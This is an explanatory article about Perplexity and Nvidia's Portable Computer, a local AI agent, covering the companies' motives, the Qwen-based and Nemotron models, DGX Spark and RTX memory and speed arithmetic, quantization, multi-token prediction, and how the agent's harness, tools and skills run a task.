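# Perplexity's Portable Computer, a local AI agent for Nvidia hardware

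## What Portable Computer is and why Perplexity and Nvidia built it

Portable Computer is an AI agent that runs on its user's own machine instead of in a company's data centre. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as file access, code and web search. Perplexity, a San Francisco company best known for its AI search engine, developed the product with the chipmaker Nvidia and released it on 25 August 2026. Nuñez (2026) covered the companies' press briefing, held the day before the release, for VentureBeat in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*. He reported that files and the work done on them can stay on the machine because the model runs there too. Every task starts on the device by default, and the app asks permission before it sends a step to a stronger model in the cloud.

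Only paying subscribers to Perplexity's Pro, Max, Enterprise Pro and Enterprise Max plans can use Portable Computer. It first ran on the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop for AI work. Accounts disagree about which other machines it supported at launch. Nuñez and TechSpot's *Perplexity and Nvidia launch "Portable Computer," a local AI agent* both list Linux PCs with an Nvidia RTX graphics card that has at least 24 gigabytes of memory. But Nvidia's post of 25 August describes support for RTX cards as "coming soon", and Deutscher (2026), in *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent*, also reports that it launched only on the DGX Spark. TechSpot links to Nuñez's article for the briefing, so it may add little support to his account. Perplexity planned to add Windows support in September.

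### A folder of tax forms

In one demonstration at the briefing, the agent reviewed every file in a small investor's folder of investment documents and 1099s, the American tax forms that report income such as dividends and interest. It flagged fees the investor was paying for no good reason.

A language model cannot do that job alone, because it only reads and writes text and cannot open a folder. It processes text in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The software around the model, known as the harness, gives it instructions, tools and memory and runs its steps. One part of the harness, the orchestrator, selects the next step and the model or tool to carry it out. With a folder of tax papers, the next step might be to open another form, add up a column of charges, or return to a statement whose totals look wrong.

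The demonstration used a local model, which runs on the user's own machine. It was a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and it kept the DGX Spark's graphics chip fully busy. The alternative, a frontier model (one of the most capable models), is available to Portable Computer only through the cloud. Perplexity charges for agent work in the cloud in credits, and its interface shows a running tally, which the presenter described as "just parked at zero" during the demonstration. Nuñez doesn't report how many fees the agent caught or missed, so the episode is little evidence of how far an investor could rely on it.

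In a second demonstration, the agent analysed a startup founder's spreadsheet on how users moved through the company's product. It did the analysis entirely on the device, then posted the results to a channel in Slack, the workplace messaging service, through a connector, which is a link that lets the agent read from or write to an outside service. Google Drive, Gmail and GitHub also have connectors. The founder's raw data stayed on the device, but the analysis went to Slack's servers, so a user who wants to keep everything local has to avoid connectors like this.

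### What came before

Perplexity had launched the original agent, Perplexity Computer, in late February 2026, and it ran entirely in the cloud. Goldman (2026) reported in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* that it used 19 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 handled orchestration and coding, Google's Gemini did deep research, and other models handled images, video and small, quick tasks. Users could give it tasks that ran for hours or even months. In March the company announced a second product, Personal Computer, which works with the files on a user's Mac but still relies on models in the cloud.

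Portable Computer is a version of Computer, though some coverage calls it a version of Personal Computer. Nate Kupp, Perplexity's vice-president of engineering for infrastructure and enterprise, told the briefing that the company had brought "the exact same UI to a fully local app", which also runs the harness and the model. Nuñez, TechSpot and Deutscher all describe it as a version of Computer, though Deutscher writes "Personal Computer" at one point where she means the new product. A day earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly eyes another investment in Perplexity AI at a $30B valuation* (2026) had said that Perplexity Computer first came out in April for the Mac, a description that fits Personal Computer much better than February's cloud agent. The difference matters in practice because, with Personal Computer, a file may be on the user's disk but the model that reads it runs elsewhere.

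Selling an agent that runs on the user's own machine was also a change of position for Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, who had argued for the cloud six months earlier, in February. The popular agent at the time was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people often ran on a spare machine with broad access to files, passwords and settings. Srinivas compared that approach to malware because it could so easily damage data or expose secrets. He told Goldman that Perplexity's agent was safer because it worked remotely in a locked-down environment.

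The two positions are partly compatible. Srinivas objected largely to how much such programs could access, and Portable Computer includes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that limits what the agent's tools can reach. According to Nuñez, the harness shuts itself off if the sandbox is unavailable, whereas open-source harnesses by default run commands with all of the user's permissions. Still, the February argument was that the agent was safe because it ran away from the user's machine. Portable Computer runs on that machine, so its safety depends much more on the sandbox.

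### The reasons the companies gave

The first reason was privacy. The tax folder illustrated it because many people would hesitate to upload their tax papers to anyone's server.

Cost is another reason to run an agent locally. An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because the harness typically has to show the model its instructions and the record of the work so far at each step. A folder that takes 50,000 tokens to read once can therefore use several times that before the job is done, and a provider that charges for cloud use will charge for the repetition. Local work uses no credits. Nvidia says in its post that local workflows do not count towards token limits and that the DGX Spark can stay on around the clock, which suits agents with long jobs. In the same series of posts that month, Nvidia also promoted a free tool that sends each step of an agent's work to the best-suited model,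 on the grounds that businesses want to hold down rising token bills. Users who work locally still have to buy the machine and pay for the subscription.

Kupp emphasized a third reason, the difficulty of setup. "Historically it's just been really painful to bring up the local AI stack," he said. Anyone who wanted a local agent had to download a model, start a server to run it, connect the tools by hand and tune the setup until it ran fast enough. Portable Computer combines the models, the harness, the program that runs the models, the tools, the connectors and the sandbox in one installation. Srinivas had made a similar complaint about OpenClaw in February, saying that Perplexity's own engineers took a long time to get it working.

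People had wanted all of this for years. Nader Khalil, Nvidia's director of developer technology, attributed its arrival in August 2026 to better models. "Local AI reached an inflection point," he told the briefing. Until recently, he said, local AI belonged to hobbyists who ran models "quantized down to be super tiny", which was fun but of little practical use. (Quantizing a model means storing each parameter with fewer bits, so that the model fits into less memory at some loss of quality.) He said new open models were good enough for real work. These are usually called open-weight models, since anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

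Khalil works for a company that sells the hardware, but recent announcements give his claim some support. In the two weeks before the launch, Nvidia announced support for three new open-weight models of about the same size, all of which can run on a single PC: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the two models that Portable Computer offered at launch. Models of this size still need quantization to fit on a 24-gigabyte card. At the common two bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes, and Nvidia's own speed figure for Qwen on a consumer card comes from a version quantized to about four bits per parameter. But quantized models of this size seem to be better than they used to be.

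Perplexity gives the models less of the credit. In a research paper released with the product, the company argued that most harnesses assume a frontier model that can handle very long inputs, choose among many tools and plan far ahead, and that small local models struggle with those demands. Its engineers found that Qwen 3.8 27B began to struggle beyond 100,000 tokens, although its advertised limit is around 260,000. Perplexity therefore wrote a leaner harness for small models and trained Qwen further to use it. It offers the result as PPLX 27B, the second model at launch. On this view, a good open-weight model was necessary but also needed the right software around it. Perplexity has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells the software, but its finding about long inputs is specific enough for others to check.

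### What each company stands to gain

Perplexity depends heavily on its agent. In *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund writes that the company gave up on advertising and the mass consumer market and is "betting everything on Computer". SiliconANGLE, citing the news site The Information, reported that Perplexity's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from less than $250 million in January to $750 million in August, and named Computer as a main cause. The Next Web's *Nvidia is in talks to back Perplexity at more than $30bn* cautions that Perplexity has published no audited accounts and that such figures come from investor briefings and secondary reports.

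Perplexity's weak point is its dependence on suppliers. It trains no foundation models of its own, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 noted in *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026), and relies on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell agents that compete with Computer. It also needs servers, and earlier in 2026 it signed a $750 million deal for Microsoft's cloud. When a step runs on a customer's DGX Spark, Perplexity pays no model supplier for it, and the customer pays for the electricity. Perplexity loses the credits it might have sold for that step but keeps the subscription, and it depends a little less on suppliers that are also rivals.

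Nvidia benefits because anyone who wants Portable Computer needs an Nvidia machine to run it. The company has spent two years selling chips for enormous data centres, and a useful local agent gives it something to sell to people at their desks. Nvidia also has to consider Perplexity as a customer. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Perplexity signs up for Nvidia’s Vera CPU* that Perplexity would run its agent workloads on Nvidia's new general-purpose processor. SiliconANGLE believes Nvidia wants to keep companies like Perplexity from trying chips made by AMD or Cerebras. Perplexity is also preparing a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for the app, which gives Nvidia another outlet for its own models.

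Nvidia already owned a stake in Perplexity, and news broke two days before the launch that it might greatly increase that stake. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* described talks about a multibillion-dollar funding round that would value Perplexity at more than $30 billion, up from $20 billion in its previous round. A follow-up newsletter, The Information's *Jensen Huang's Manic Moves*, reported that Nvidia planned to lead the investment. Neither company would comment. The many other reports are not all independent. For example, Outlook Business cites Reuters, which cited The Information.

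The companies had reportedly also discussed a technology licence, but outlets disagree about which company would receive it. According to 虎嗅网, Nvidia first considered paying billions of dollars to license some of Perplexity's technology and hire some of its staff, and the talks then moved to an ordinary purchase of shares. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia In Talks To Invest In Perplexity At $30 Billion+ Valuation* gives the same sequence, and Deutscher also reports that Nvidia would take the licence. The Next Web instead reports that Perplexity would gain access to Nvidia's technology, and could not tell whether the idea was still being considered. The first version is more likely, since three outlets share it and a plan to license Perplexity's technology fits with a plan to hire the people who made it.

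The Next Web worried that Nvidia is in effect financing its own orders through such deals. Nvidia's equity commitments had passed $40 billion in 2026 alone, nearly all of them to companies that use the money to buy Nvidia chips. The talks also affect how much weight to give Nvidia's praise for Portable Computer, since Nvidia was a Perplexity shareholder considering a far bigger stake.

By early December 2026 there was still no report that the round had closed. In October, *Perplexity Valuation 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) found that most of the valuations in circulation dated from the 2025 round. Sacra's company profile, *Perplexity*, which includes revenue estimates for November, still gives $20 billion as the latest valuation. Meanwhile, the business kept growing. On 17 November a Chinese newswire item, 东方财富网's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元*, quoted Perplexity's chief executive as saying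 that annualised revenue had just passed $1 billion.

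## The local models and the hardware that runs them

Portable Computer launched with two models, Qwen 3.8 27B and PPLX 27B, which is Perplexity's retrained version of it. The two are the same size and need the same hardware. Alibaba's Qwen laboratory released Qwen 3.8 27B on 14 August 2026, eleven days before Portable Computer came out. Its Apache 2 licence, which Willison (2026) mentions in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, lets a company modify the model and ship the result.

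Qwen 3.8 27B is a dense model, meaning it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. It accepts images and video as well as text, so it can read a scanned tax form. Qwen's model card lists a context window (the most tokens a model can take into account at once) of 262,144 tokens, which developers can extend to about a million. But the model performs poorly beyond 100,000 tokens, so that number is more useful for estimating how much memory a task needs.

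Perplexity made PPLX 27B by post-training Qwen, which means training the finished model further for a particular use. Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen for general work, and Perplexity added another round for its own harness. The fullest description is in Build Fast with AI's *Perplexity Portable Computer Review* (2026), a fairly weak source because a company that sells AI courses compiled it largely from Perplexity's launch material. It reports that Perplexity trained the model inside the Computer harness on synthetic tasks, which were based on how people use Computer but included no real user data.

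Training of this kind usually has the model attempt invented tasks with the product's real tools, then adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The review doesn't say whether Perplexity worked this way, how many tasks it used or how it judged success. A model trained inside the harness needs fewer instructions in its prompt than an ordinary model because it has already learned to use the tools. Perplexity reports a gain of about three percentage points over plain Qwen on its own test of office work.

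There may have been a third model at launch, Qwen 3.6 35B. Hernan Quijano, a Jon Peddie Research analyst who attended the briefing, writes in *Nvidia and Perplexity partner to bring AI to local hardware* that users could also choose this model and that Perplexity post-trains it too. He names it throughout his article, so the name is unlikely to be a slip, but Deutscher and Nvidia don't mention it. The hardware news site HotHardware says that initial support covered only Qwen 3.8 27B.

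### Nemotron 3.5 Lightning

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters, slightly more than Qwen, but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The machine has to hold all the experts in memory because the router may pick any of them for the next token, but it reads and computes with only the chosen few. This makes the model much faster than a dense model of the same size.

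Nvidia trained the model partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, here Nemotron 3 Ultra, and also trained it on popular agent harnesses. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running models, wrote in an introduction with Nvidia's team that a frontier model is meant to plan the work while Lightning carries out the frequent, well-defined steps. Portable Computer does nearly the opposite, since its orchestrator runs on the local model and uses the cloud for help with hard steps. Lightning might therefore suit the routine steps of a local task better than the planning. Nvidia seems to have a similar role in mind, since it describes Perplexity's planned variant as a model for "ultra-fast responses".

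vLLM puts Lightning's throughput at up to four times that of open models of similar size. That figure is plausible, because *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on an earlier model with the same architecture, claimed up to 3.3 times the throughput of comparable models. But on a test of agent tasks, Lightning was at most 30% faster than Qwen 3.6 35B at about the same accuracy, and that is the difference a user waiting for a finished task would notice. Lightning also handles only text, so unlike Qwen it can't read scanned pages directly.

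It is unclear whether Lightning has shipped in Portable Computer. At launch, Nvidia, HotHardware, Quijano and Deutscher all said it was still to come. Nvidia's *Sparks Fly* (2026), published in early September, promotes both Lightning and Portable Computer but doesn't connect them. Neither Nvidia nor Perplexity appears to have announced Lightning's arrival in Portable Computer since.

HotHardware reports that support for a wider range of local models is on the way, which would matter to people who want to use their own. The many models its writer saw in a demonstration, including ChatGPT and Claude, were cloud models. Portable Computer also uses a separate Nvidia speech model, Nemotron 3.5 ASR, for dictation.

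### The DGX Spark

The DGX Spark runs on Nvidia's GB10 chip, which combines a 20-core Arm processor with a Blackwell-generation graphics processor. Dell and other manufacturers sell their own versions of the machine. Nvidia's specification lists 128 gigabytes of unified memory, which both processors share. In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has its own memory, called VRAM, and a model has to fit into it to run at full speed. Few consumer cards have more than 24 gigabytes.

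The DGX Spark's weak point is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from memory. Its bandwidth is 273 gigabytes per second. According to the AI bench's *NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2026), that is about 27% of the bandwidth of an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card from 2022. The 273 figure can be calculated from Nvidia's *Hardware Overview*, which lists a memory connection that is 256 bits (32 bytes) wide and runs at 4,266 megahertz, because this type of memory transfers data twice per cycle.

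Nvidia advertises that the DGX Spark supports models of up to 200 billion parameters. A model that size fits in memory because it takes 100 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. But if it were dense, the machine would have to read all 100 gigabytes for each token and could generate fewer than three tokens a second. According to Quijano, Perplexity said at the briefing that it had weighed capability against responsiveness when choosing its models, so it had reason to avoid much larger dense models.

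### Why 24 gigabytes is the minimum

How much memory a model needs depends mainly on how many bits store each parameter. Quantizing Qwen from 16 bits to 8 shrinks it from 54 gigabytes to 27, and going to 4 bits shrinks it to 13.5. Actual files are somewhat bigger because developers keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision and have to store scaling factors alongside the compressed numbers. The "4-bit" version that Willison ran is 17 gigabytes, or about five bits per parameter.

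The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. An attention layer, which relates each token to earlier ones, stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far. It keeps them in a cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In most language models every layer has a cache, which grows with the length of the text.

Only 16 of Qwen's 64 layers work this way. The other 48 use a design called Gated DeltaNet, which condenses the earlier text into a store of fixed size. In each of the 16 attention layers, a token's key and value each have 4 × 256 = 1,024 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes 4,096 bytes per layer, or 65,536 bytes across all 16. A context of 100,000 tokens needs about 6.6 gigabytes of cache. If all 64 layers kept this kind of cache, it would need about 26 gigabytes, more than a 24-gigabyte card can hold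 even before loading the model.

| Bits per parameter | Parameters alone | Memory Unsloth recommends | Parameters plus cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB | 60.6 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB | 33.6 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 17–19 GB | 20.1 GB |

The recommendations in the table come from *Qwen3.8*, a guide by Unsloth, a company that makes quantized models, and they leave little room for long texts. The minimum is 24 gigabytes because even a 4-bit version is too big for a 16-gigabyte card, the next common size down. An 8-bit version doesn't fit on a 24-gigabyte card.

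Even a 24-gigabyte card is tight. A 17-gigabyte model leaves about 7 gigabytes free, and 100,000 tokens of cache would use nearly all of that. The program that runs the model and the computer's display also need memory. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 cuts those 100,000 tokens to 3.3 gigabytes, which fits comfortably, but the full window of 262,144 tokens would still fill or overflow the card. HotHardware notes that when the cache outgrows the card, some programs spill into the PC's main memory, which is much slower, and others, including vLLM, won't run.

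Quijano gives a commercial reason for the figure: of the Nvidia hardware he considered, 24 gigabytes was the smallest amount of memory found across a wide range of machines, so one release could reach all of them. He names the RTX 5090 as the only qualifying consumer card, but he counted only the current generation. HotHardware adds two older 24-gigabyte cards, the RTX 3090 and 4090. Quijano thinks the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model would need heavy quantization to run on a 24-gigabyte card and would leave little room for a cache, and he advises owners of such cards to start with the 27B models.

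On a machine with unified memory, the model shares that memory with the operating system and every open program, so the minimum is higher. When Perplexity later brought a fully local mode to the Mac, it recommended 36 gigabytes, according to Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes*.

### What quantization costs in quality

Neither HotHardware nor Quijano reports how many bits per weight Portable Computer uses, but a model that has to fit on a 24-gigabyte card with room for a cache can't use many more than four. A developer who posted a 4-bit version for the DGX Spark on Nvidia's forum tested how much quality it lost. The post, *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, reports that the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics, fell only slightly, from 83.49% to 82.92%.

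Unsloth tested its own 4-bit version more strictly, by measuring how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token matched the original's. The two agreed 92% to 97% of the time, most often on code and least often on chat. At 95%, they would differ about 25 times in a 500-token answer. Most such differences are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. But an agent writes file names, sums and commands, where one wrong token can spoil a step, and it may take hundreds of steps. MMLU has one short answer per question, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over many steps, and its result probably makes quantization look slightly safer for agents than it is.

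The DGX Spark has enough memory to avoid the problem. It could hold the 16-bit version and a full 262,144-token cache, which together take about 71 gigabytes, but the model would run more slowly.

### How fast the model can write

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter the model uses. With a single user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. There is therefore a simple upper limit on speed:

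tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The DGX Spark's memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second limits how fast it can run Qwen 3.8 27B. At 16 bits, the model takes up 54 gigabytes, so the limit is about 5 tokens per second. The limit is 10 tokens per second at 8 bits, 20 at an ideal 4 bits, and 16 with Willison's 17-gigabyte file.

HotHardware reports that a dense model like this runs at 12 tokens per second on the DGX Spark. That is above the 8-bit limit, so the figure must refer to a version of about four bits. It is three quarters of the limit for a 17-gigabyte file, which is about what one would expect from good software. Willison measured 15 to 30 tokens per second across a DGX Spark and a MacBook Pro. He doesn't give separate results for each machine, but the lower end fits the DGX Spark.

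Long texts slow the model down further, because the chip has to read the cache as well as the parameters. At 100,000 tokens, it reads 17 gigabytes of parameters and 6.6 gigabytes of cache for each new token, and the limit falls from 16 tokens per second to fewer than 12.

HotHardware gives 60 tokens per second for Nemotron. Three billion active parameters take only 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which would allow 182 tokens per second, so the mixture-of-experts model falls much further short of its limit than the dense one. When so little data has to move, other work takes up more of the time, such as choosing the experts and starting each calculation. HotHardware had not yet tested Portable Computer and gives no test conditions, so these are rough figures for the two kinds of model. The Nemotron figure is close to the 60 to 66 tokens per second that a DGX Spark owner reported on Nvidia's forum,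 in *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B optimizations on single Spark*, for chat with a Qwen model that also has about 3 billion active parameters.

### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction gets around the limit by producing more than one token from each reading of the parameters. A small add-on to the model guesses the next few tokens with little computation, and the full model then checks all the guesses in a single pass. It keeps them up to the first wrong one, replaces that one with its own token, and the process starts again. Since the chip reads the parameters only once per pass, three accepted tokens take little more time than one. The guesses affect the speed of the output but not its quality, because the full model checks them all.

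Nvidia reported in early summer 2026 that the technique, together with other improvements, doubled the speed of the previous 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Willison's DGX Spark, it made Qwen 3.8 27B about 72% faster. The same speedup would raise HotHardware's 12 tokens per second to about 21.

A related method, DFlash, uses a separate small model to propose a block of tokens at once. OpenZeka's *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark*, a tutorial from a company that sells the machine, measured 47.9 tokens per second with the newer DFlash2 and a 4-bit model. The small model proposed eight tokens at a time, and the main model must have accepted at least two or three of them per pass on average to reach that speed.

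Perplexity seems to use the same method, since Quijano saw the label "Qwen 3.8 27B DFlash2 (GB10)" on the model in the launch demonstration. HotHardware's figure of 12 tokens per second therefore probably understates how fast Portable Computer generates text on a DGX Spark. But OpenZeka's test used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens, and an agent with a long record of its work would run more slowly.

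The gain also depends on how predictable the text is. With the previous 27B Qwen model and DFlash, the owner on Nvidia's forum got 38 to 40 tokens per second for code but 23 to 25 for chat. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less reliably. DFlash raised the same owner's 35-billion-parameter Qwen above 90 tokens per second on code but slowed it in short chats from the usual 60 or more to about 44. One likely reason is that each guessed token may need different experts, so checking several guesses means reading more parameters.

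Deutscher reports that Perplexity added multi-token prediction to PPLX 27B. According to Qwen's model card, the original Qwen model already had this feature, so Perplexity more likely retrained or replaced it than introduced it.

### Speed and the time a task takes

A model that generates text faster can still take longer to finish a task if it writes more. These models produce reasoning text before they answer, and it can be far longer than the answer. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz ran 25 tasks from his own work, such as researching startups and summarizing articles, on the dense Qwen 3.8 27B and the mixture-of-experts Qwen 3.6 35B. The mixture-of-experts model was more than twice as fast, at 113 tokens per second against 52. But it used an average of 1,143 tokens per task, compared with 369 for the dense model, and took 10.0 seconds instead of 7.2. Another AI model, which judged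 the answers without knowing which model wrote them, rated them almost equally.

Tunguz used different hardware, so the result might not carry over to a DGX Spark. For the same token counts at HotHardware's speeds, the dense model would take 31 seconds at 12 tokens per second, and the mixture-of-experts model would take 19 seconds at 60. With DFlash2, at about 48 tokens per second, the dense model would take 8 seconds. The case for adding Nemotron therefore depends on how much Perplexity's guessing-ahead speeds up each model and how many tokens Nemotron spends on reasoning.

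Qwen 3.8 27B can reason too much. It runs at its highest reasoning setting by default, and when Willison asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it took 21 minutes and used 22,276 reasoning tokens to produce 3,223 tokens of output. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes but drew a worse picture. Willison recommends starting with little or no reasoning. According to Qwen's model card, however, too little reasoning in agent work can lead to more mistakes and retries. For Portable Computer, the reasoning setting could matter as much as the machine, and Perplexity's harness could choose it for the user.

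### Reading a long prompt

An agent usually reads far more tokens than it generates, and the two tasks have different bottlenecks. All the tokens in a prompt are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them each time it reads the model's parameters. vLLM's suggested settings for Nemotron on the DGX Spark allow 16,384 tokens at a time. With those settings, the chip has to read a 17-gigabyte model seven times to process a 100,000-token prompt, and those seven reads take less than half a second in total.

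The arithmetic takes longer. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 100,000-token prompt requires about 5.4 quadrillion operations, plus those needed to compare tokens with one another in the attention layers. Nvidia rates the DGX Spark at up to one quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision. Reading the prompt would take more than five seconds at that rate, and it takes longer in practice because software seldom gets close to the peak and often computes at higher precision.

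Computation usually limits the processing of long prompts more than memory bandwidth does, although the AI bench attributes the DGX Spark's slow prompt processing to bandwidth. Contrary to Deutscher's description, multi-token prediction doesn't speed up prompt processing, because the machine already has the text and doesn't need to guess it.

Programs such as vLLM can avoid processing the same text twice by keeping the cache from the previous step. This helps an agent a great deal, because most of its prompt stays the same from one step to the next.

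### An RTX 5090 instead

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of VRAM, a quarter of the DGX Spark's memory. But its bandwidth is about 1,790 gigabytes per second, more than six times the Spark's. A 17-gigabyte version of Qwen 3.8 27B can therefore generate at most about 105 tokens per second without guessing ahead, compared with 16 on the Spark.

Nvidia measured 131 tokens per second on the RTX 5090, with multi-token prediction and a 4-bit version of the model. Willison's test on the DGX Spark also used multi-token prediction, with the same program and 4-bit format, so it is a better comparison than OpenZeka's. If the DGX Spark ran at about 21 tokens per second, as estimated above, the RTX 5090 is about six times as fast, which is close to the ratio of their bandwidths. However, the RTX 5090 speed is the manufacturer's own measurement. LMSYS (2025), a research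 group that develops software for running models, tested both machines independently, but that was in October 2025, with older models, and it warned that software updates might soon make its DGX Spark results outdated.

For one agent working on one task with a 27B model, the RTX 5090 is the faster machine, and its smaller memory is sufficient. With the model loaded, 15 gigabytes remain, enough for about 230,000 tokens of 16-bit cache, which is more than twice the practical limit of 100,000.

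The DGX Spark's memory becomes useful when several jobs run at once. The cloud version of Computer splits long tasks among subagents, and eight subagents with 100,000 tokens each would need 52 gigabytes of cache, which the DGX Spark can hold and the RTX 5090 can't. The chip can also use each reading of the parameters for all eight subagents. In OpenZeka's test, eight simultaneous requests ran at 27.6 tokens per second each, or 221 in total, compared with 47.9 for a single request. Those requests were short, and eight long ones would be much slower because the chip would also have to read eight large caches. Quijano likewise thinks the DGX Spark is suited to running several models in one agent's workflow.

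He also saw that the DGX Spark was using 80% of its 128 gigabytes of memory during the demonstration, and took this as a sign of how much memory a task needs beyond the model itself. That figure may overstate the need, because programs that run models often reserve a large block of memory for the cache at the start, whether or not a task fills it. In the forum post on the 4-bit Qwen model, one DGX Spark had reserved room for a cache of 2.56 million tokens, nearly ten times the model's standard context window.

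## How the agent carries out a task on the device

The machine and the model determine how fast each step of a task can run, while the harness determines how many steps there are and how much text the model reads at each one. According to Perplexity's September release notes, which Releasebot reproduces, the orchestrator, tools, local search, task queue and model are all on the user's machine. Perplexity also names a planner, a tool router and a scheduler. The coverage doesn't describe exactly what these parts pass to one another, but parts with these names do much the same jobs in most agents.

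### From a spreadsheet to a Slack message

The startup founder's task from the briefing shows how the parts fit together. The founder's spreadsheet was a CSV, a table in plain text. In September, Nvidia described a fuller version of the same job, in which the founder asks why activation has gone flat and the agent looks for the point where new users drop out between installing the product and completing a first task.

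The orchestrator receives the request and passes the goal to the planner, which returns a list of steps: find the file, check what its columns mean, count the users at each stage, write up the findings, and post them. In most agents the planner is the same language model working from a different instruction, so the quality of a local agent's plan is limited by what a 27-billion-parameter model can do. If a step reveals something unexpected, such as a date column in two formats, the orchestrator can request a new plan.

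The steps then go into the task queue, a record of which ones are finished, running or waiting. A durable queue keeps this record on disk, so a task can resume after a crash or a restart. The scheduler starts a queued step when the step is ready and the machine has capacity to run it. Most steps need the same graphics chip, so two tasks running at once will compete for it.

A short spreadsheet job hardly needs a queue or a scheduler. They are more useful for the long-running, always-on agents that Nvidia recommends the DGX Spark for. ZimaSpace's *What Is Perplexity Portable Computer?* points out that a chatbot can wait for the next message, but an agent may be in the middle of processing files or retrying a tool that failed. In *Rethinking the role of CPUs in AI*, Shen (2026) argues that the hard part of running an agent continuously on the DGX Spark is more often receiving events, preserving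 context and keeping the whole system stable than any single call to the model, and that much of this work falls to the CPU. Shen was writing for Arm, which designs CPUs.

The tool router receives one step at a time and matches it to a tool. To find the file, it can use the local search index, which takes a query and returns the names of matching files and perhaps the relevant passages, so the agent doesn't have to open every document on the disk. To count users, it can use the shell, a program that runs typed commands. For the last step, it uses the Slack connector.

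Whenever the agent needs the model, the harness sends a prompt to the inference engine, the program that runs the model. The prompt contains the instructions, descriptions of the tools and the record of the task so far. The engine returns text, which may include a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record and sends the longer prompt back to the engine. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer. The engine handles only tokens and has no access to Slack or the founder's files, which makes it fairly easy to replace. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* reports that users will be able to bring their own model and inference server. Nvidia says the built-in setup on Windows uses llama.cpp, a popular open-source engine.

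The model can analyse the spreadsheet without reading all of it. An export with 50,000 rows of 20 tokens each would come to a million tokens, far more than fits in Qwen's context window. But the model can read the first few rows, write a short script that counts the users at each stage, and run it in the shell. The script processes all 50,000 rows and returns perhaps a dozen numbers. It also adds correctly, while language models often make mistakes when they add without running code. Nuñez doesn't say whether the demonstration worked this way, but it would have had to if the file was large.

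### Why a small model needs a different harness

The record of a task grows with every step, and on a long task it can pass 100,000 tokens, the length at which Perplexity found that Qwen 3.8 27B starts to perform worse. The model can accept text up to the length of its advertised context window, but it may not use all of that text well. Models tend to overlook details in very long prompts, especially in the middle, and an agent that does so may repeat a step or fail to follow one of the user's conditions. Neither Nuñez nor Deutscher reports how Perplexity measured the decline or how steep it is, so 100,000 tokens is better treated as a working limit than as a point where performance drops sharply.

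General-purpose harnesses are built for frontier models and use up much of that allowance before the task begins. As an invented example, suppose a harness fills 40,000 tokens with instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds 1,500. The prompt will reach 100,000 tokens after 40 steps. If the instructions and descriptions take only 4,000 tokens, the agent gets 64 steps. These extra steps show why Perplexity worked so hard on the fixed part of the prompt.

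Perplexity began with the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of every request, and kept it short. A short prompt frees space at each step and gives a small model fewer rules to confuse, but it covers fewer unusual cases. For example, a longer prompt might tell the agent what to do when two files have the same name, which the model here has to work out. This should affect PPLX 27B least because Perplexity trained it inside this harness. Plain Qwen and models that users bring themselves have had no such training, so they may need instructions that the harness leaves out.

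Perplexity also limited the number of core tools. Every tool needs a description in the prompt, and a small model is more likely to pick the wrong one from a long list. The agent can read files and PDFs, run shell commands, take dictation and search the web, according to Tom's Guide. The shell makes up for many missing tools, since the model can write a script to convert a file or draw a chart. But the model has to write the script correctly, and it may need several attempts at a job that a dedicated tool would do in one call.

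### Skills

The agent gets more specialised knowledge from skills, which Deutscher describes as collections of files with instructions and other material for a type of work. The first skills cover areas such as online research, data science and coding. The harness loads a skill when a task needs it and unloads it afterwards. For the founder's spreadsheet, the agent might load the data science skill for the analysis and unload it before writing the Slack message. If ten skills took 5,000 tokens each, keeping them all in the prompt would use half of the practical limit.

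Loading skills on demand works only if the agent recognises when it needs one. A small model that starts on the spreadsheet without loading the skill may count the same user twice, a mistake the skill's advice would have prevented. Unloading a skill is also risky, because the agent may return to the analysis later without the instructions it followed the first time.

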